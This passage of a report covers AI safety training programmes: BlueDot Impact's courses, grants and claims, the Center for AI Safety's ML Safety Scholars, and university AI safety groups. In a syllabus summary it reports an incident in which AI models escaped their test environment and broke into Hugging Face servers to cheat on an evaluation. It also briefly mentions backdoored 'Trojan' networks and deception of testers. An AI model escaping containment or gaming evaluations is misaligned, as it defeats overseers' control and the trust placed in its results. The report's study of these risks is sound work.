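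Six months may be an overestimate for a part-time course. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, cited a survey of the fellowship's alumni in which 10% said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months and another 14% said by one to six months. These figures are for publications rather than jobs, but most alumni did not report a gain of even one month, and MATS offers far more support than a weekly discussion group.

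The value of an early start also depends on how much time is left. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and says the main purpose of MATS is to speed people up. If only the next two years mattered, the 20 redirected people would contribute 40 years of work, slightly less than the 43 years gained by starting the 85 six months early. Redirection would matter much more to someone who expects several decades of useful work.

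### A study that could settle it

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed, a method evaluators call a regression discontinuity design. Organizers usually score applications and set a cutoff. People just above and just below it should be much alike, because scores are imprecise. In one exercise she cites, a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. One of the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "below average". If noticeably more of those just above the cutoff are working in the field 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference.

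Most of the data already exists. An organization would take its old application scores and look up both admitted and rejected applicants online, much as BlueDot did for the people it admitted. It would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their data. Other commenters advised publishing the definition of success in advance and having someone classify the applicants' careers without knowing who had taken the course. These steps would address much of the concern about BlueDot evaluating its own course.

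The 2022 course alone is too small for a useful comparison of applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. Thomas-Walters writes that all 17 programmes reject a large majority of applicants, but this round rejected only 108 people, and fewer still would have been close to the cutoff. Suppose 36% of those just above it entered the field and 30% of those just below it did. That gap is about as large as the 6% of participants whom BlueDot believes it redirected. With 50 people on each side, the margin of error on the gap would be about 18 percentage points. Detecting the gap reliably would take roughly 1,000 people on each side, so BlueDot would have to combine many rounds, or several organizations would have to combine their data.

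The comparison group also has to go without the course, which is hard to ensure when the readings are free online. Rejected applicants could study the readings alone, join a campus group that used the same curriculum, or apply again for the next round. If many did, their careers would look similar to the participants' even if the curriculum had helped both groups.

Some commenters doubted that people near the admissions cutoff are the right ones to study. One, who works on the training programme ML4Good, said that it runs mostly for its three best participants, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. A comparison of people near the cutoff would miss them. In reply to a similar objection, Thomas-Walters said that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a job in the field without help. Her design would show whether admitting a few more people is worthwhile,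 but she accepts that it might not show whether a programme should exist.

A lottery would avoid some of these problems. Organizers would choose the applicants they considered suitable, admit some of them at random and follow both groups. Kidd objected that MATS could not do this because its mentors are volunteers who choose whom to work with, and weaker choices would waste their time. Others thought it unfair to turn away a strong applicant by chance. Both objections carry less weight for an introductory course, where participants don't need a particular mentor and anyone who loses the lottery can apply for the next round. In 2022 the organizers struggled to find enough facilitators. A course with more suitable applicants than places has to turn some of them away whether or not it uses a lottery.

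## How BlueDot Impact rebuilt and enlarged the course

### Replacing manual work with software

The founders set up BlueDot Impact in August 2022 and at first ran the course much as they had in Cambridge. At the start of 2023, according to BlueDot Impact, the readings were on a static webpage, and staff still had no reliable record of who had done the reading or attended. Moving one person to a different cohort took a staff member five to ten minutes. A new course could start only every four or five months.

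During 2023 the team built a website where participants tick off readings and submit exercises, a video-call service that records attendance, and a tool for changing cohorts. By the end of the year, the same number of staff could start a course every month. Logistics had been a full-time job during the 2022 round, but by 2024 it took about a fifth of one person's time.

Adam Jones, a technical specialist at BlueDot, reviewed the new system in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). He reports that every applicant received a decision within nine days of the closing date. Successful applicants entered their free hours, and a program sorted them into cohorts by availability and experience. Of those who confirmed a place, 93% attended their first meeting. Participants asked to switch cohorts 1,052 times during the course, and the software handled 85% of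 these requests automatically. Making that many changes by hand would have taken roughly 90 to 175 hours.

Some of the automation caused problems. One program removed anyone who missed two meetings in a row, but a bug made it remove other people too, and staff had to sort out the confusion. Jones found no clear sign that the program reduced absences. The website also lost some participants' exercise answers, and 16% of responses to the final survey included complaints about its bugs.

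BlueDot considered charging for the course so that it would depend less on grants, but kept it free. Applicants disagreed about what price was reasonable. Some would have distrusted a course that cost less than $500, while others would have paid no more than $85. Several strong candidates, especially students and civil servants, said that the cost would keep them out.

### Facilitators and discussions

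BlueDot later asked far more of its facilitators than the Cambridge organizers had in 2021. According to the AI Safety Fundamentals recruitment page *Why facilitate?*, applicants had to know the curriculum and have worked in a relevant area, such as machine learning research or public policy. They then trained for two weeks in leading discussions, with two hours of independent study and a two-hour meeting each week.

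Facilitators earned £80 for each main session and £60 for shorter ones, or £1,180 for a 14-week cohort. The page gives the hourly rate as £27 to £40, which implies two or three hours of work per £80 session. It also gives applicants an estimate of about five hours of work a week, which would make the rate £16 an hour. People who led several cohorts earned more per hour because they prepared the material only once.

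In 2024 BlueDot also recruited Teaching Fellows, who each led five to ten cohorts. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow* explains that it wanted to work more closely with facilitators on their teaching. By 2026 facilitators' pay had reached $250 a session, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's job listing *Facilitator*. The listing asks for expertise well beyond the curriculum, so someone who had just finished the course, as many early facilitators had, would no longer qualify.

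Facilitators follow a written plan for each meeting. In "think-pair-share", for example, participants consider a question alone, discuss it in pairs and then report to the group. Participants also role-play, debate and teach one another. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) notes that a couple of people found the plans repetitive by the end, but that BlueDot kept them because they worked well for teaching the ideas.

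As people dropped out, some cohorts became too small for a good discussion. BlueDot disbanded these and moved the remaining members to other cohorts. This split up people who had got to know each other and forced some to change their meeting time. One cohort and its facilitator got little warning and no chance to continue. Facilitators also lost pay for the sessions they no longer led.

### The June 2024 course as a test

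The June 2024 course had eight weekly sessions followed by a project of about 20 hours. The project phase had changed the most since the early rounds. In February 2023 it had no structure and, by BlueDot Impact's account, was not helpful. In March 2024 staff rearranged the cohorts before the projects began, which BlueDot Impact later considered a mistake. In June participants stayed in the same cohort, planned their project with a template, set weekly goals and looked at good examples from earlier rounds.

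| Measure | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who attended session 8 | Not recorded | 71% | 67% |
| Participants who submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects rated high-quality | Not reported | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | Not reported | 15% | 28% |

Jones suspects that attendance fell because BlueDot had added a session, which made the course a week longer. The two attendance figures may not be comparable, since the March course had only seven sessions before the projects began.

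The rise in submissions is good evidence that more participants finished a project, but it doesn't show why. BlueDot changed several things at once and had no comparison group, so the new templates may have helped or the June participants may have been more diligent.

The quality ratings are weaker evidence because the judges changed. Staff, facilitators and personal contacts rated earlier projects, but in June BlueDot hired judges through an open application process, and they may have been more generous. If 42% of submitted projects had been rated high-quality, as in March, the share of all participants who produced one would still have risen from 15% to 21%. Almost half of the improvement therefore comes from a higher submission rate, which does not depend on the judges.

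Jones treats attendance and projects as proxies for BlueDot's goal of getting more people to do useful work on AI safety, which can take years to observe. In the meantime, Jones used interviews with participants, conversations with facilitators and the projects themselves to judge whether the course gave people the motivation, skills and knowledge they needed.

The verdict on both motivation and skills was "okay, but not excellent". Some participants did not grasp how serious a catastrophe could be, or misunderstood which kinds of safety work BlueDot considered important. Most people's ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones went from "poor" to "okay", and their writing was only slightly better than in the March round. Hiring managers had told BlueDot that applicants often lacked these skills. Staff considered admitting only people who already had them, but too few such people applied.

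The course was most successful at teaching the material. Most of the participants interviewed could explain the main safety techniques, and every session except the second had an average rating above 4 for its readings. But a determined reader could learn much of this from the free curriculum alone, so these results are weaker evidence for the value of the meetings. Participants said that the discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading.

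### The cost of finding participants

Most participants in the March 2024 course came through referrals. Paid advertising brought in so few that Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, could not tell how much priority it deserved. For the June course, BlueDot advertised on five platforms and recorded the cost per applicant.

Advertising on LinkedIn cost the least, at £76 per application and £228 per accepted applicant. Clicks on Twitter cost about an eighth as much as those on LinkedIn, but few led to applications, and each accepted applicant cost £345. Reddit had the cheapest clicks, at 17p, but cost £1,575 per application. BlueDot accepted nobody who came through Reddit or Blind, a forum for technology workers. DEV Community, a site for programmers, produced no applications. If people from LinkedIn stayed as long as other participants, BlueDot paid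 about £340 in advertising for each one who attended session 8.

Professional staff and software also added to the cost of the course. In a 2024 appeal to donors, BlueDot Impact put the cost at £1,200 per student in 2023, almost three times the £440 of the 2022 round, though the two figures may not cover the same expenses. It expected the cost to fall to £550 in 2024 as the number of students rose from 800 to about 3,000. The new systems were therefore worth their cost only if BlueDot could fill a much larger course.

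### Why strategy now comes before technique

BlueDot Impact improved its teaching but still had trouble choosing course content, because it was "not certain what exactly we need people to be working on." Staff looked for a plan whose actions would be feasible and, if all carried out, enough to make AI go well. The plan also had to set out how individuals could contribute and extend beyond a single country or a short period. They found no plan that met these conditions.

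In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, whose results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot decided that its courses were too narrow and interviewed more than 50 people in the field. The interviewees disagreed about strategy because they feared different things. Those most worried about terrorists and other bad actors might want governments to control AI training, but those most worried about a few people gaining too much power might want many groups to build AI while society prepares for the damage it could do.

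BlueDot Impact responded with an approach called defence in depth, which relies on several safeguards in case one fails. Its five layers are preventing the training of dangerous AI, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what AI systems can do, withstanding attacks, and adapting society to advanced AI. The approach suits a course provider because people can work on different layers without agreeing on one strategy. But it works best if the layers fail independently, and a system that could deceive its testers might get past several at once.

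This is why BlueDot now recommends a course on strategy before one on techniques. Someone worried mainly about engineered pandemics needs different skills from someone worried about AI systems that escape human control. The Cambridge course taught everyone about misaligned AI and then the technical remedies for it, so it had largely chosen which problem participants would prepare to work on. Starting with strategy also responds to the weakness Jones found in 2024, that participants knew the techniques but did not always see which problems mattered most.

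### From students to professionals

Defence in depth also requires people whom university courses rarely produce, such as treaty negotiators, cybersecurity specialists and crisis-response experts. BlueDot had already promised in its 2024 appeal to train "influential decision-makers" in government and industry, arguing that governments struggle to attract skilled staff while technology companies have strong incentives to move fast. It made its courses part-time because it expected the most capable people to have demanding jobs.

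Li-Lian Ang, whom BlueDot hired in late 2022 as its first employee, similarly argues in *What even is a generalist?* (Ang, 2026) that the field has to bring in experienced people from outside. Most AI safety organizations have fewer than 20 staff and are less than five years old, so hardly anyone in the field has learned how to expand a company from 5 people to 50 or recruit senior staff. This fits Zurek's finding that experienced managers are scarce.

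BlueDot could also rely on others to teach students. By 2024 about 100 student groups were running their own versions of its courses, often using old copies of the curriculum and spending hundreds of hours on manual work. BlueDot planned to offer them its software in 2025. In return it would learn who was taking part and could pass that information to employers.

Students can still apply. In 2024, BlueDot stopped asking about applicants' universities on its form because the answers did not predict success very well. Even so, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes one of its three intended audiences as people who are "at a top university or recently graduated". The other two are researchers and engineers who want to move into safety work.

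### What BlueDot offers in late 2026

Most people begin with AGI Strategy, a free 25-hour course. Participants cover the same content over either five weeks or five days. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, each unit combines three hours of reading and writing with a two-hour video call for about eight people, led by an AI safety expert.

The September 2026 syllabus of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* opens with the race to build AGI and the reasons for rapid progress. One lesson covers an incident in which, according to Ang, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The third unit covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. The fourth compares strategies, including proposals to control the pace of AI development, and has a lesson on objections. Participants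 then choose a focus and make a plan. An earlier 2026 version devoted the fourth unit to defence in depth, so this framework, which is behind the new courses, has already become less prominent in the first one.

After AGI Strategy, participants can specialize. BlueDot Impact listed these courses in July 2026:

| Course | Hours | Expected background |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | None |
| Frontier AI Governance | 25 | AGI Strategy recommended |
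| Technical AI Safety | 30 | Basic knowledge of how language models learn |
| Biosecurity | 30 | No biology needed |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 | Coding experience; Technical AI Safety recommended |

Technical AI Safety keeps several topics from the original reading list, such as human feedback and interpretability. It also covers AI control, which aims to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad goals. In 2024, staff considered dropping AI control because participants found it less relevant than the rest of its session.

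The technical project is now a separate course with its own application and weekly advice from an expert. People who want only an overview no longer have to leave a project unfinished. But someone can complete AGI Strategy without writing anything longer than an optional one-page plan, so completion is weaker evidence that they can do the work.

BlueDot also gives grants, which matter more now that it recruits people with salaries to lose. By late 2026 BlueDot Impact had awarded almost $12 million:

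| Type of grant | Size of award | Number awarded | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Up to $20,000 | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career transition | $20,000 to $200,000 | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
| Seed, for new projects and organizations | $20,000 to $200,000 | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |
| Media | $20,000 to $200,000 | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |

The first 77 rapid grants averaged about $650, and most paid for computing power or access to AI models. A career transition grant lets someone work full time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* asks applicants what the money would change, including whether the move would happen without it. BlueDot's own career figures often don't show whether people would have moved without its help. Other funders also pay for career changes. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft,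 decided to change careers after a BlueDot course, and Coefficient Giving funded Souly to leave the job and take a master's degree.

Some participants start organizations instead of joining them. When BlueDot launched AGI Strategy in 2025, it set aside $1 million for projects. According to BlueDot Impact, the course attracted 15 founders who had each already raised at least $1 million. In the first two months, BlueDot gave out $130,000 for work on AI insurance and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In a separate experiment, staff chose a problem, the shortage of protective equipment for a pandemic, and then looked for experienced entrepreneurs to solve it. They preferred experienced entrepreneurs to junior people because they considered past success the best predictor of future success.

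Founders can also attend Incubator Week, a five-day programme. A May 2026 listing on the Effective Altruism website offered strong teams $5,000 on the spot and up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress, with a chance at $200,000 for the best teams. For people who want to learn about the field full time, BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco from February 2027, with flights, housing and food included.

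### How many people BlueDot has trained

BlueDot's published totals vary with the date and sometimes within a single page.

| Date | People trained | Total money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2,000 | Not given |
| 2025 | About 5,000 | $34 million |
| July 2026 | Over 5,000 | $35 million |
| Late 2026 | Over 10,000, or 12,000 | $71 million |

The July 2026 figures were probably out of date. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024, so the total was already 4,800 by the end of 2024. The AGI Strategy page gives the two late 2026 figures, "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. These can both be true, especially if only some of those trained finished a course and became alumni, but the page does not define either term. The totals also depend on whether someone who takes two courses counts twice, since BlueDot now encourages people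 to take more than one.

BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and its total funding roughly doubled by late 2026. It had a team of five in late 2025. It has since moved its headquarters to San Francisco and plans to grow to 50 staff within a year.

### The claim that 25% find impactful roles

BlueDot Impact states on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". A copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* shows that the claim was there by March 2026. The home page does not define "graduate" or "impactful role", or give the method, the response rate or the courses the figure covers.

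The figure is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot writes on its Technical AI Safety page that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. In late 2025 it estimated that only about 2,000 people in the world worked full time on AI safety. Its 2025 figure comes closer, with around 1,000 of about 5,000 people trained (20%) in "high-impact jobs", though that count had no six-month limit.

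BlueDot may be using a narrow definition of a graduate. In March 2024 it gave certificates to people who attended almost every session, or who attended most sessions and submitted a reasonable project. If only people who stay to the end count as graduates, and 67% stay, as in June 2024, then 25% of graduates is about 17% of everyone who starts, which would still be 1,700 people out of 10,000. "Impactful roles" may also include jobs in biosecurity, short fellowships or work that BlueDot's own grants pay for. Or the 25% may describe only recent participants or survey respondents.

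The move towards professionals also makes the 25% claim harder to interpret, because an experienced engineer or civil servant can probably change jobs within six months more easily than a second-year student. The percentage could therefore rise even if the teaching stayed the same. Some of these people would have found an impactful role without the course. BlueDot tried to separate them out in its study of the 2022 round, but its home page doesn't do so for the 25%.

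## ML Safety Scholars: teaching machine learning first

The Cambridge course and BlueDot Impact taught newcomers mainly through weekly discussion of readings. In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, instead paid students, mostly undergraduates, to study machine learning almost full time in an online programme called ML Safety Scholars (MLSS). The students spent five weeks on lectures and programming before they reached safety research.

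Many safety researchers run experiments on neural networks, and newcomers who have never trained one cannot do this work. The Center for AI Safety's *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* called Richard Ngo's Cambridge curriculum the best conceptual overview, but argued that nobody had yet taught experimental safety research in a university-style course with lectures and assignments. It added that most introductions relied on readers being unusually open to the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival, and that machine learning researchers might not be.

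### The syllabus

Applicants needed calculus, programming and some linear algebra or statistics, but no machine learning. The organizers planned nine weeks and ended up running ten.

| Weeks | Subject | Main topics | Source of lectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Machine learning | Linear classifiers, gradient descent, regression | MIT |
| 3–5 | Deep learning | Neural networks, image recognition, language models, reinforcement learning | University of Michigan, New York University |
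| 6–8 | ML safety | Hazard analysis, robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Hendrycks |
| 9–10 | Final project (optional) | Chosen by the student | None |

Hendrycks's lectures borrow from safety engineering, which studies accidents in fields such as aviation. Engineers split a risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability to it. In the course, alignment reduces the hazard of a model pursuing the wrong goals, monitoring reduces exposure by catching problems early, and robustness makes systems less vulnerable to unusual or hostile inputs. One monitoring lecture covers "Trojans", networks that behave normally until a particular input triggers behaviour an attacker has planted. The Center hoped that methods for finding Trojans would also detect an AI that behaved well only until it could turn on people.

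Students also read some of the same material as Ngo's participants, including Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and had to attend a one-hour discussion each week. These discussions went badly. There were too few teaching assistants to lead every small group, and some students were in online rooms where everyone else had their camera off. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme and wrote a retrospective on it, advised against holding discussions without a facilitator. The teaching assistants' 16 office hours a week, spread across time zones, worked much better.

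### Learning to read a research paper

The most popular assignments taught students to read research papers. The curriculum, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, required 11 papers between weeks 3 and 8. At first, students only had to summarize each paper in at least 150 words. From week 4, they had to cover every section and then describe a "nontrivial strength or weakness" that the paper did not mention.

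One paper that week was *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, by Kaiming He and colleagues. Very deep networks had been making more errors than shallower ones, even on the images used to train them, although the extra layers could have done no harm by passing their input along unchanged. In the paper's design, each block of layers computes a correction, F(*x*), to its input *x*, and passes on *x* + F(*x*). To leave the input unchanged, a block only has to learn to make F(*x*) zero, which is easier than learning to copy *x* through several layers.

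A student who understood this could write the summary, but the judgement took more thought. A good answer would be that He and colleagues expect the method to work on other kinds of data but test it only on images. It would not be enough to say that the paper leaves the cause of the original problem unexplained, because they admit that. One graduate said the exercise felt like "roleplaying as a researcher", and many told Woodside that papers now intimidated them less.

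The programming assignments tested whether students could apply an idea. One was on anomaly detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike anything in the training data. A simple method gives an input a higher anomaly score when the model is less confident. If an image classifier is 98% sure of its answer, the score is 0.02, and if it is 55% sure, the score is 0.45. The lecture list in *Schedule* includes a standard measure of such methods, AUROC, which is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random familiar input. If three familiar images score 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, and two anomalies score 0.30 and 0.45, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

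### Who took part and who finished

More than 450 people applied, and the Center admitted just over 100, a far smaller share than the Cambridge course had accepted earlier that year. Few of the students who finished MLSS were new to AI safety when they started. Two-thirds had read a book about it, 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, and 90% had some previous contact with AI safety or effective altruism.

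63 students graduated and 41 dropped out, a completion rate of about 61%. BlueDot's June 2024 course, which took far less time, kept only slightly more of its participants. MLSS applicants had confirmed that they were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many later said they had thought the figure was exaggerated. The most common reasons for leaving were personal, family or health problems (13 students) and wanting to spend the time on other things (12).

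Staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, including at least two who seemed to have enrolled only for the money. The Center expelled those two. Plagiarism was more common among students who were struggling. Officially, students could get extra time only for reasons such as illness, but staff nearly always granted it to others who asked. Woodside suspected that some students quit because they thought they would be refused. Woodside also believed that a more generous policy might have reduced cheating, and recommended giving everyone a few late days to use for any reason.

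Women were much more likely to drop out than men. Woodside estimated that their odds of leaving were 5.5 times as high, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. Based on the percentages in the retrospective, about 30 women started and 12 finished. Women cited personal, family or health reasons for leaving more often than men did. Woodside regretted not contacting students who were falling behind, especially women.

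The stipend was $4,500, or $4,000 for students who did not do the final project. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend, but only five said it was their main motive. It probably widened access, although it also gave some students a reason to cheat.

### What graduates said at the end

All 63 graduates completed an anonymous survey because the Center required it before paying the last of the stipend. Few of these programmes get a complete response, but the survey left out the 41 people who had quit.

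Most graduates (78%) spent more than 20 hours a week on MLSS, and 47% spent more than 30. Over ten weeks, most therefore spent at least 200 hours, compared with about 30 hours of reading and discussion in the Cambridge course. The deep learning section, which 62% called "very useful", was so demanding that students spent only about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three. Even so, two weeks at 20 to 30 hours a week is more time than the whole Cambridge reading list required. Woodside suggested cutting the opening machine learning section, which students found less useful, to make more time for safety.

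MLSS led 44 of the 63 graduates to see AI safety as a more important problem, and one to see it as less important. If none of the dropouts came to see it as more important, about 42% of all students did. Woodside later thought the course should have included more arguments against AI risk.

Many graduates were already trying to work in AI safety, and MLSS made them more confident in that choice. It made some others less keen on safety research, which Woodside thought reasonable for people testing whether the work suited them. First- and second-year students were more likely than older ones to say the course had made them feel suited to the field. This finding is weak because Woodside tested nine survey answers against gender, year of study and region, and with at least 27 comparisons, a few would probably look significant by chance.

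Plans reported at the end of a course are poor evidence of the careers people will go on to have. Half the graduates were in their first or second year of university that autumn, so most of them would not look for a full-time job for years. The survey also had no comparison group. Woodside wrote that the real test would be a follow-up survey in the spring, but the Center does not appear to have published one.

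### The Center's estimate of its value

The Center did publish a forecast. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. The value of one student's career is

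*scientist-equivalence* × *ability* × ∫ (*hours* × *relevance* × *productivity* × *time discount* × *chance of staying in AI*) d*t*,

where the integral covers 60 years. Scientist-equivalence combines the student's chances of reaching various jobs with a weight for each. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Relevance is the value the Center places on a research topic compared with adversarial robustness. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

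The post starts with a simple case. A student with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, who would work on relevant research for 58 years only because of the programme, is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. On that basis MLSS scores 64, which implies about 55 students for its $330,000 budget. Stipends would take up about three-quarters of that money. The post then adds more realistic assumptions one at a time:

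| Research years per $1 million | Cost and student numbers | + Career chances | + Ability and relevance | + Productivity, staying in AI and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLSS | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| $2,000 stipends for undergraduate research | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |

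MLSS produces 6.4 research years in total, or about 230 hours of standard research per student, which is roughly as long as many of them spent on the course.

The last step has the largest effect on the absolute figure, reducing it about fiftyfold. In the model, research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so work done eight years from now is worth about 17% as much as the same work done now. The stated reason is that research fields grow quickly, so early contributions matter more. But this step reduces the value of the undergraduate stipends by almost the same factor, so it cannot explain why they rank so far above MLSS.

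The post attributes MLSS's low ranking mostly to relevance, because it assumes the course would change students' future research topics only slightly. Its intermediate figures suggest that other assumptions matter at least as much. The stipends are almost three times as cost-effective as MLSS after the first step, and almost ten times as cost-effective once career chances are included. Adding ability and relevance raises the ratio to 18. The student group's lead comes largely from timing, since some of its members are PhD students who will do research sooner.

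Relevance is still the most contestable assumption. According to the post, two plausible views about which research topics matter could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold. The Center used its own view. A follow-up survey could at least have shown how many students changed topics. The post describes most of its inputs as second-hand, given "following a short moment of thought". A commenter asked which inputs were based on evidence from the programmes and which on the Center's opinions, but nobody replied. The model also assigns no value to policy work, including that of any MLSS graduate who went into government.

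### What replaced the programme

The Center did not run MLSS again. The cost-effectiveness post calls it "discontinued" and says the Center expected its replacement, Intro to ML Safety, to be better value. The published estimates probably did not prompt the change, because they came out in July 2023 and *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* gives a starting date of February 20. Money may have been a reason, since the FTX Future Fund had paid for MLSS and shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

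The replacement kept Hendrycks's safety lectures and dropped the machine learning teaching. The Center for AI Safety's *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* asked for 5 to 10 hours a week over eight weeks, paid eligible students $500 and required a solid background in deep learning. It referred people without that background to the MIT course and then the Michigan or New York one, mostly the same courses MLSS had used. Beginners now had to learn on their own what MLSS had paid and helped its students to learn. This made the course much cheaper per student, but it removed the support that Woodside had considered the main reason to run MLSS, since anyone could already watch the lectures for free.

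By late 2026 the Center for AI Safety's main courses for beginners were no longer technical. Its home page promotes a free three-module course on Coursera, a commercial teaching platform, about the causes of AI progress, its risks and how to govern it. The material comes from Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which is also free online. The home page does not feature Intro to ML Safety or the $2,000 student scholarships, both of which appear on an older page, the Center's *CAIS Field Building*.

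The Center has also taught the textbook as an online course, and says it has trained more than 1,000 people. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025), the Center invited political scientists to join a round that would run from November 2025 to February 2026 and take about five hours a week. Participants spend the last four weeks on a project. The best projects of 2025, according to *Featured Projects*, included a method for detecting attacks on groups of AI agents and a study of whether China could centralize its computing power.

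## How groups spread across universities

BlueDot Impact and the Center for AI Safety ran their courses centrally for participants anywhere, but many students encounter AI safety through a club started by a few classmates, usually with a reading list written by others. By September 2026 there were nearly 100 such clubs worldwide, according to *Head of Groups*, a job advertisement from Kairos, the nonprofit that now provides most of their outside support.

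### How many groups there are

The earliest count dates from mid-2022, when an organizer at Georgia Tech published an essay encouraging students elsewhere to start groups. The organizer knew of 16 groups with significant AI safety activities, such as a local version of the Cambridge course. The essay's list, however, has 17 entries: 11 in the United States, five in Britain and one in Montreal. Fourteen were effective altruism groups that had added AI safety to their activities. In November 2022 the organizer raised the count to about 30.

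| Date | Number | What the number covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 16 | Groups with significant AI safety activities, including effective altruism groups | Georgia Tech organizer |
| November 2022 | About 30 | The same | Georgia Tech organizer |
| 2024 | About 70 | AI safety university groups, with no further definition | Guide by organizers |
| Spring 2025 | About 50 | The network of groups that Kairos supported | Kairos |
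| Autumn 2025 | 51 | Universities with a student in Kairos's fellowship for organizers | Kairos |
| Autumn 2025 | Nearly 100 | The "global network" of groups | Kairos |
| September 2026 | Nearly 100 | The same | Kairos |

These figures count different things, so they can't be read as a trend. The 2022 counts cover the groups one person had heard of that did enough work on AI safety, whatever they called themselves. The 51 universities, in 11 countries, are only those with a current member of Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship. Experienced organizers can apply for a grant without joining it, so some of the oldest groups may be missing. The fall from 70 to 50 therefore doesn't mean that 20 groups closed. It is also unclear whether the network grew during the following year, because Kairos used the same phrase, "from a few dozen to nearly 100", in both job advertisements.

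In July 2023 the Washington Post published a report on the groups, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The Post reported that AI safety groups had recently appeared on about 20 American and European campuses, fewer than the Georgia Tech organizer had counted eight months earlier.

Totals also don't show which groups have closed. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. They list New York University as having no group, but it appears in both the 2022 list and the Post's report, so its group had probably stopped meeting by 2026.

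Even so, the growth is hard to dispute. Nine university groups ran the Cambridge course in spring 2022, and three and a half years later Kairos was supporting organizers at 51 universities. The groups are also more geographically spread out. Organizers at the University of Turin and at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil have taken part in Kairos's programme, and students have founded groups in Buenos Aires and Vancouver.

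### How a new group starts

In 2022 a student could start a group with little preparation. The Georgia Tech organizer suggested that about ten hours of learning about AI safety was enough. Richard Ngo's curriculum and a facilitator guide supplied the content, so the founder mainly had to advertise the course to computer science students, sort applicants into cohorts and lead weekly meetings. Students too busy for that could spend a couple of hours advertising the online course from Cambridge instead. Those who wanted a local course but could not lead it could use remote facilitators who had taken the Cambridge course.

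Effective altruism groups already had members who knew the arguments about AI, and about 50 of these groups had built up their membership with an introductory discussion course on effective altruism. The same format worked for AI safety and reached new people. At Georgia Tech, about 30 of the 33 participants in the AI safety course had no previous contact with the effective altruism group that ran it.

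Groups relied on university mailing lists and free books for publicity. The Georgia Tech group gave a copy of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about AI risk, to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. By 2024, when organizers worried less about finding applicants and more about keeping them, they had come to prefer a 15-minute application.

Two British groups used different formats. At Imperial College London, the effective altruism group ran a weekly paper discussion for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and PhD students in computing. It gave away more than 100 books and took 11 members on a research retreat, where they worked on entries for a contest about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. A PhD student who helped run the group also gave a lecture on long-term AI risk in one of the university's courses. Oxford's group aimed to reach more people. About 70 people came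 to the first talk in its speaker series, and about 60 joined its version of the Cambridge course. Oxford also had full-time staff who had graduated, and researchers nearby who could supervise summer projects.

Founders in places without such a community had to find other ways to reach students. In Buenos Aires, a sympathetic faculty member emailed students on the group's behalf and came to most of its sessions. The organizers also presented a safety paper at an AI reading club and handed out flyers in AI classes, with moderate success.

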